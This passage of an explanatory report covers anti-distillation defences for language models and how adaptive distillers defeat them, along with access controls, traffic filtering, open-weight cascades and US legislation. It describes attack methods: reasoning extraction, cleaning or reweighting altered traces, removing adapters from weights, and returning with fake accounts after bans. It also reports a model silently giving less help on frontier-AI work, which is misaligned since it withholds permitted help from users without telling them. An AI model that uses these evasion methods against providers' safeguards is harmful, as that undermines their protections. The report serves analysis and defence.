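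This defence depends on the provider detecting most of a campaign's requests. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered half or fewer of the training answers, students did about as well as normal, and they did clearly worse once at least three-quarters of the answers were altered. A provider that missed half of a campaign's requests would therefore gain almost nothing. If it suspected an honest user by mistake, that user would get digressions and false starts without knowing why.

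### What counts as breaking a defence

The results above mostly assume a naive trainer, who asks each question once, keeps every answer and trains on all of them equally. A company that has spent millions on distillation is unlikely to be so careless. If its first student performs badly, it will look at the data and change its approach.

Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies the attacker's query budget, data budget (the number of different questions the attacker has available), and what the service lets a user send and receive.

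The limits don't apply to anything the attacker does afterwards on their own computers, because the provider can't prevent it. A defence counts as broken when a student trained within the limits does nearly as well as one trained on the unprotected teacher.

They tested antidistillation sampling with the same models and 5,231 school arithmetic questions, at five strength settings that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. In the original tests, students trained at the stronger settings did worse than they had without distillation. After simple cleaning of the collected text, which takes no extra queries, students did better than without distillation at all five settings.

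Students almost fully recovered at the three weakest settings when the query budget was at least twice the number of questions. Allowing one optional input feature, which some providers offer and others have withdrawn, added about 5 points, and with enough queries it nearly removed the protection at every setting. The same defence could therefore reduce a student's accuracy by 40% or by only a few per cent, depending on a choice that most papers don't mention.

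A defence that makes the teacher wrong more often forces honest users to ask again. If half the answers were wrong, a user would need two attempts on average, and there is no reason to suppose that someone distilling the model would make fewer. Libon and colleagues allow the distiller as many attempts as an honest user would need, and call this the matched-utility budget. The budget grows with the strength of the defence, so a provider that strengthens its defence must also assume that an attacker will make more queries. Under this budget, students recovered almost completely at the stronger settings.

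Allouah and colleagues reached the same conclusion by treating distillation as a game. The provider alters the answers, within a limit on how far they may stray from the original model, and the trainer then chooses which answers to emphasise. In their experiments, an adaptive student only gave more weight to the answers that seemed most useful, without sending extra queries or rewriting anything. The table shows teacher and student accuracy in per cent, and the teacher's writing time compared with normal.

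| Test | Defence | Teacher | Naive student | Adaptive student | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6 |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9 |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling looks worthwhile against a naive student, which loses 23 points while the teacher loses 5. Against the adaptive student, both lose 5 points. The leakage in the table is a lower bound, because a trainer with more resources could use the same method and others as well.

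The other defences have passed some adaptive tests and failed others. Ma and colleagues tried to make their rewritten traces useful for training again, using a small paraphrasing program and a method that emphasises key steps, but both made students perform even worse. Ngo and Chattopadhyay also found that a paraphrasing program didn't restore their altered answers. A capable language model did restore them by tidying them up, and they acknowledge that this can substantially undermine the protection. Ma and colleagues didn't test such a model, so their rewritten traces may be more vulnerable than they appear.

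Dao and colleagues let the student's trainer discard the most unusual-looking traces. With the teacher at 79% accuracy, this raised the accuracy of the student trained on the adapter's traces from 47.3% to 51.8%, slightly above the 50.0% for the student trained on traces from antidistillation sampling. With the teacher at 65%, the adapter's student rose from 34.2% to 44.6%. The adapter kept a small advantage only at the mildest settings, where it protects least.

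Javaheri and colleagues found that defences that look effective right after distillation can fail once the student model is also trained with reinforcement learning. These defences include the trace summaries that leading providers use.

The defences still make distillation more expensive. Doubling the number of queries doubles the bill, but the bill is often small. For example, making a trainer buy the data for R1's students twice would add about $260,000 at o1's price, which might deter a university group but would hardly matter to a large company. More requests also give the provider more chances to notice a distillation campaign, which may help it more than the damage to the data does.

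All these tests used small models, and most used school or competition mathematics. Nobody has published a comparable test on a leading model, or on the long programming tasks that make up much of the reported campaigns.

Libon and colleagues warn that companies, courts and regulators may rely on a defence that has passed only a weak test. They say this could be worse than having no defence, because people would stop looking for a better one.

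### Which defences survive public release?

The provider's service applies most of these methods, including antidistillation sampling, the product of experts, summaries and style changes. Anyone who downloads the weights chooses the software that turns logits into text, so they can use ordinary sampling, read the full trace and skip any rewriting. Only changes trained into the published weights remain in the downloaded copy.

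| Defence | Where it acts | What is left when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or summarised traces | Provider's service, after the model writes | Nothing |
| Antidistillation sampling, product of experts | Choice of each token | Nothing |
| Trace rewriting | Second model, after the first writes | Nothing |
| Style changes | Model's internal states, shifted by the provider's software | Nothing |
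| Logit matrix, logit adapter | Learned parts added after the last layer | Nothing if the parts are separate; possibly something if the developer merges them into the last layer |
| DOGe | Weights of the last layer | The change itself, until someone trains it away |

The idea of training a model to be a bad teacher predates today's language models. In 2021, researchers working on image classifiers trained a "nasty teacher" that kept the right label on top but gave misleading probabilities to the wrong ones. An ordinary teacher's probabilities for the wrong labels had allowed Hinton and colleagues' student to recognise a 3 without ever having seen one.

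The trick suits image classifiers because users normally see only the top label, so the distortion doesn't affect them. But a language model samples its words from its probabilities, so if a developer distorts the small probabilities, some wrong tokens will appear in the text users see.

DOGe, short for "defensive output generation", applied a similar idea to language models in 2025. As Fang and colleagues describe it, the developer fine-tunes only the teacher's last layer, the matrix that turns its final internal state into logits. The training pushes the teacher's probabilities away from those of a proxy student by maximising the KL divergence between them. The defence needs no special software, so it would remain in place if the developer published the model.

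DOGe has drawbacks even for a hosted model. Ma and colleagues found that it lowered the teacher's accuracy and sometimes made its text unnatural, and that a developer can't adjust the defense's strength without retraining. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay reproduced DOGe, they saw nonsensical tokens and words that switched to another language.

Dao and colleagues' adapter is the closest 2026 successor, but as designed it is easy to remove. Anyone who holds the weights can set δ to 0, which "recovers the original teacher exactly". A developer could try to prevent this by merging the protection into the model. The logits are Wh, where W is the last layer's matrix and h is its input. If the adapter is also a matrix, A, the developer could replace W with W + A. With Fang and colleagues' matrix, M, the replacement would be MW. The public would then receive one altered layer with no separate part to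 switch off. Both teams designed their methods for hosted models, and a brief search found no test of either on published weights.

Like other weight safeguards, a defence merged into the weights would be vulnerable to fine-tuning, and a change confined to one layer leaves the rest of the network, where most of the ability lies, unchanged. Existing anti-distillation methods aren't designed to survive fine-tuning. A developer would have to combine them with tamper-resistant training, which in outside tests has often failed after a few hundred steps. Nobody appears to have tried this combination, but if it worked, a distiller would have to repair the teacher first, so tamper resistance would matter for distillation.

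Even a tamper-resistant version would do little if it protected only the model's text output, because someone running the teacher privately can use its logits and query it without limit. A developer who wants to keep a capability from spreading gets better protection by removing it before release than by trying to make it harder to distill.

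## Can access limits, detection and law hold distillation back?

Even if a provider can't make its answers useless for training, it can control who gets them and how many they get. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90% to 99%. Such controls work only on hosted models, and they lose much of their value once someone publishes a good model distilled from the protected one. The law adds little so far. The US government has condemned unauthorised distillation and members of Congress have introduced several bills, but none appears to have become law by December 2026.

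### Customer checks and volume limits

A provider can ask customers to prove who they are before it opens an account. CNAS lists billing addresses, payment methods and account age among the available evidence. Such checks catch careless fakes and customers from countries where the provider doesn't sell. They also make honest users hand over documents and wait for approval. An independent researcher may have no company to vouch for them, and a Chinese programmer who only wants help with code falls under the same regional ban as a laboratory collecting training data.

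Limits on request volume protect a model's broad ability much better than they protect one narrow skill. DeepSeek trained its R1 students on about 800,000 examples, which would take more than two years to collect at 1,000 requests a day. But Allouah and colleagues taught a small model school arithmetic with about 5,000 problems, which would take five days at that rate. A cap low enough to stop someone from collecting 5,000 answers would also shut out many ordinary businesses, since a large help desk could send that many requests in a day.

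### Looking for distillation in the traffic

A provider can screen each request for signs that someone is collecting training data. It can also compare accounts to find groups that act together, which may expose a campaign whose individual requests look ordinary.

Anthropic uses a two-stage filter to block attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* by 许, a Chinese news article on the company's October announcement. The filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of honest requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. Accounts that keep attempting extraction get lower usage limits, and since 24 September customers have had to pay for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake.

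The effect of a 0.1% error rate depends on how much honest traffic there is relative to distillation traffic. Suppose a provider receives 100 million honest requests a day and its filter catches 90% of distillation requests. The filter will wrongly block up to 100,000 honest requests a day. If a campaign sends 3 million requests a day, about Alibaba's reported peak, the filter will block 2.7 million of them, and about 96% of all blocked requests will be distillation. If the campaign sends 30,000 a day, the filter will block 27,000, and only about 21% of all blocked requests will be distillation.

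Anthropic has also restricted how customers can use the encrypted reasoning that Claude's API returns. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, customers must now send this reasoning back with the unchanged conversation that produced it. The rule covers every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 and, on four other models, accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Many honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten them or add tools partway through. They now have to adapt their software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, even though this can use many more tokens.

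Some safeguards are hard for users to notice. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its distillation filter visibly passed suspicious requests to a weaker model. But for requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic made Fable less helpful without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objected that no clear line separates such work from other AI research, including safety research, so the limits would probably catch more than Anthropic intended. Within days Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible (Willison, 2026). Ngo and Chattopadhyay's method, which secretly changes the style of answers to suspected distillers, would raise the same objection.

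### How much a 90% to 99% cut achieves

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. A provider can count only the extraction it recognises, so the true reduction could be smaller.

The remainder could also be large. One per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba between May and July would be 1.5 million. That is nearly twice the number of examples that R1's students trained on, although many of the exchanges probably contained no extracted reasoning.

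Students can also learn a lot without the full reasoning. In Anthropic's own test, reported in the same Chinese article, a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's complete reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real programming problems. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, about a tenth lower.

Anthropic says its defences also cost it meaningful revenue, because it refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It has asked other providers to adopt similar measures, since distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model. A provider that does nothing keeps the revenue from that traffic, but may later lose customers to a competitor trained on its answers.

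### Keeping the strongest models from general sale

Withholding a model is a more reliable protection, because nobody can distil a model they can't query. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the general public because of its hacking ability, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Withholding a model also keeps it from honest users, including people who would have used it to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic later sold Fable 5 widely, with the same hacking ability behind strict filters. Soon after the launch, a user who asked "What is protein?" was sent to a weaker model.

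Withholding Mythos may have delayed comparable models by only a few months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes an American AI developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits without human help by September 2026. Its level was comparable to that of Mythos Preview five months earlier. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling the cyber skills of leading American models, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from distillation. Zhipu may have learned some of it from other models that were on sale and developed the rest itself.

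### Gaps in what providers can see

Customers can buy access to the same model from more than one company. CNAS gives the example of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all serve. If a distillation campaign uses several providers, each one sees only part of the campaign.

Amazon says it doesn't share its cloud customers' questions or the models' answers with the companies that developed the models. Customers with confidential data, such as hospitals and law firms, need that promise, but it may prevent a developer from noticing distillation on Amazon's service. Amazon itself can see the traffic, though CNAS thinks privacy commitments may limit how it uses the data. Cloud companies also have less reason than developers to look for distillation, because they earn money whichever model a customer chooses. The rule on preserved reasoning partly addresses this problem, since Anthropic also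 applies it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services.

The third gap is resale. Some intermediaries are ordinary businesses that let software developers reach many models through one connection, while others sell unauthorised access in countries where the provider doesn't operate. The provider may see only the intermediary, not the person sending the requests. Blocking the intermediary would also cut off its honest customers. Bans may not deter unauthorised resellers much, since one lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses. The provider can still screen the content of requests, even when it can't tell who sent them or connect them to a larger campaign.

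Providers could fill some of these gaps by sharing signs of distillation with one another. Some already do through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that providers' lawyers are cautious because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. CNAS adds that the Stored Communications Act limits what providers may disclose about their customers, and that it is unsettled how the Act applies here.

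In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. CNAS and Just Security both call for a similar statement about distillation. CNAS also suggests that companies exchange hashes, short codes computed from a piece of data, so that two companies that receive the same prompt can discover the match without showing each other the prompt. If companies share information, however, a customer whom one company wrongly suspects could lose access to several.

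### Why an open-weight teacher leaves no log

None of these measures reaches a person who has downloaded an open-weight teacher, because the developer has no account to check or limit and no record of the questions and answers. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model sees the requests it handles, but a customer it turns away can run the same weights elsewhere.

### When a student becomes a teacher

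The same holds for an open-weight student of a restricted model. Suppose, for illustration, that a restricted teacher scores 80 on some test and the best open-weight models score 40. A company with access to the teacher trains a student that recovers 60% of the gap and scores 64, then publishes the student's weights. A second developer distils that student into its own model, which started at 40, and recovers 60% of the 24-point gap between them. The second developer's model now scores 54.4, so it has recovered 36% of the original gap. The second developer never sent a request to the restricted model.

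The second developer can probably do better. It has the first student's logits and can query it without limit, while the first company could see only text and had to pay for it. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, training with logits recovered far more of the gap than ordinary fine-tuning on text. The second developer can also start from the published student's weights and keep all 64 points, so it needs distillation mainly if it wants a smaller model or already has its own base model.

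Just Security cites evidence that capabilities spread in this way. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, a Taiwanese think tank, argues that a few Chinese laboratories extract capabilities from American models and that others in China then pick them up from open-weight releases and published designs. It calls this a "distillation cascade". The effect may extend beyond China, since Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models. If those Chinese models had learned from Claude or GPT, NVIDIA has gained some of its American competitors' capability through China.

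Such a chain is hard to trace because, as the House Homeland Security Committee points out, anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. Still, a restricted model keeps some of its lead after the first release, since a published student can't pass on skills it never learned. Meanwhile, the provider can build a stronger model.

### What contracts and existing law cover

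Providers' terms of service generally forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing model. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, says providers have mostly not enforced this term. Before the recent Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent instance of a provider restricting a company's accounts. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk first replied that AI companies generally distil one another and then said "Partly."

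DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone train other models on R1's answers. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, also open-weight, allows this too, but the names of any resulting models that are published must begin with "Llama". A developer who wanted to enforce a stricter open-weight licence would have no log to show that someone had broken it, and would have to argue from the student's behaviour.

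In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary on law-ai.org, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that other legal claims against distillation look weak. US copyright requires a human author, so a provider ordinarily can't claim copyright in text that its model wrote. Distillation also doesn't copy the provider's software. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner tries to keep secret, but a provider gives its model's answers to anyone with an account.

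The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is a better but narrow fit. Since the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate the Act. People who use false identities to get back in after a ban could be violating it, because they are bypassing an access control. Sokhansanj concludes that the law should address how people get access and not treat the answers as the provider's property.

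Sokhansanj's argument about trade secrets depends partly on facts that may have changed. In July 2026 Sokhansanj saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining a model's full hidden reasoning, and accepted that the legal position would be different if they were. In October Anthropic reported that distillers were extracting fewer reasoning tokens than before, so distillers had evidently been obtaining some. One lawsuit had already included a trade-secret claim based on tricking a model into revealing information, but it settled before the court ruled on the claim.

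### What the US government has done and proposed

The White House memorandum NSTM-4, which Michael Kratsios signed on 23 April 2026, commits the administration to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop good defensive practices with them. It also commits the administration to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable, but does not itself impose a penalty. Just Security reports that the State Department then told its diplomats to warn other governments about distillation and sent Beijing a formal message.

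The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would go further. The government would have 180 days to identify foreign entities that had extracted capabilities from American models, and would publish their names. Officials would then have to decide whether to put those entities on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with controlled goods. The president could also choose whether to freeze their assets, and Just Security argues that this discretion gives the president bargaining power.

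The U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, aims in its official title to protect "closed-source, American-owned" models, so an open-weight teacher would fall outside that aim. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that spending under the bill would be about $35 million through 2031.

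The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to the legislative tracker The Lobby (2026). In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, and a brief search found no later vote. If the bill hasn't become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

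Members of Congress have proposed related measures. The table summarises them, drawing on CNAS, CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) and Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology through cloud services and APIs | Not yet law in June 2026 |
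| China FIREWALL Act | Stop federal agencies from buying Chinese AI models or software built on them | Introduced 1 October 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Stop the Defense Department from using models from named Chinese companies, or models derived from them | Proposal in mid-October 2026 |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them | Announced 22 October 2026 |

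The first proposal addresses a weakness in the Entity List. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat answers from an AI model as a controlled item, so listing a company may not stop American providers from serving it. Listing a company can achieve little by itself, as with Zhipu. The Commerce Department listed it in January 2025, yet Anthropic reported a large campaign by the company in June and July 2026. As of mid-October, Zhou had found no sign that the government had listed any company because of distillation.

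CNAS wants the president to use emergency economic powers in stages. The government would first freeze the assets of intermediaries and bar American companies from providing AI services to the Chinese developers involved. If the developers continued, it would freeze their assets too. Just Security supports phased pressure but warns that full sanctions would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

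Section 1651 shows how hard it is to write a rule that follows capability from teacher to student. According to Zhou, it would cover models whose weights or training data derive substantially from a listed company's model, including through distillation. It might exclude an American model such as Nemotron, depending on how officials read "substantially".

### The dispute over how far the rules should go

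China says distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic also calls it "widely used and legitimate". The American complaint is mainly about fraudulent access. Chinese officials have said they are open to acting against intellectual property theft, but American law may not treat distillation as that kind of theft. According to CyberScoop's report on the AI Cyber Defense Act, the companies making the complaint also face lawsuits from writers, artists and news organisations, who say the companies trained models on their work without permission or payment.

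Lambert wants providers to be able to stop customers from tricking models into revealing their reasoning, but objects to calling this "distillation attacks". Academics and small companies routinely use distillation, and Lambert fears that vague rules would expose them to legal risk while Chinese companies continued anyway. Lambert also worries about restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Replacing those models would take at least six months, and in that time many American researchers might move to closed systems or leave the field.

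Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, proposes barring contract terms that forbid distillation. Small American developers could then distill openly; many already distill, though its legality is unclear. Providers would lose a contractual claim they have seldom used, but could still act against fake accounts and hide their models' reasoning. They might respond by selling fewer of their best models to the public.

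Supporters of stronger measures want to gain time. Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop that each month in which China can't copy American progress is a month for building safeguards. Stronger measures would gain much time only if distillation contributes a lot to Chinese models. Sokhansanj doubts that it does, partly because DeepSeek had built strong models with far fewer exchanges than its rivals in Anthropic's February count. Sokhansanj wants NIST to measure the contribution before Congress adopts stronger rules. Anthropic's July count for DeepSeek was much higher, which weakens that example, though those exchanges came after the models Sokhansanj had in mind.

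Lambert also passes on investor Kevin Xu's argument that the current situation may suit American companies. If Chinese developers rely on distillation to stay close behind, they may never learn the techniques needed to take the lead. Cutting them off would give the United States a short-term advantage but might force them to learn those techniques. Lambert compares this with the debate over export controls on advanced chips, which slow Chinese companies now but also encourage them to develop their own.
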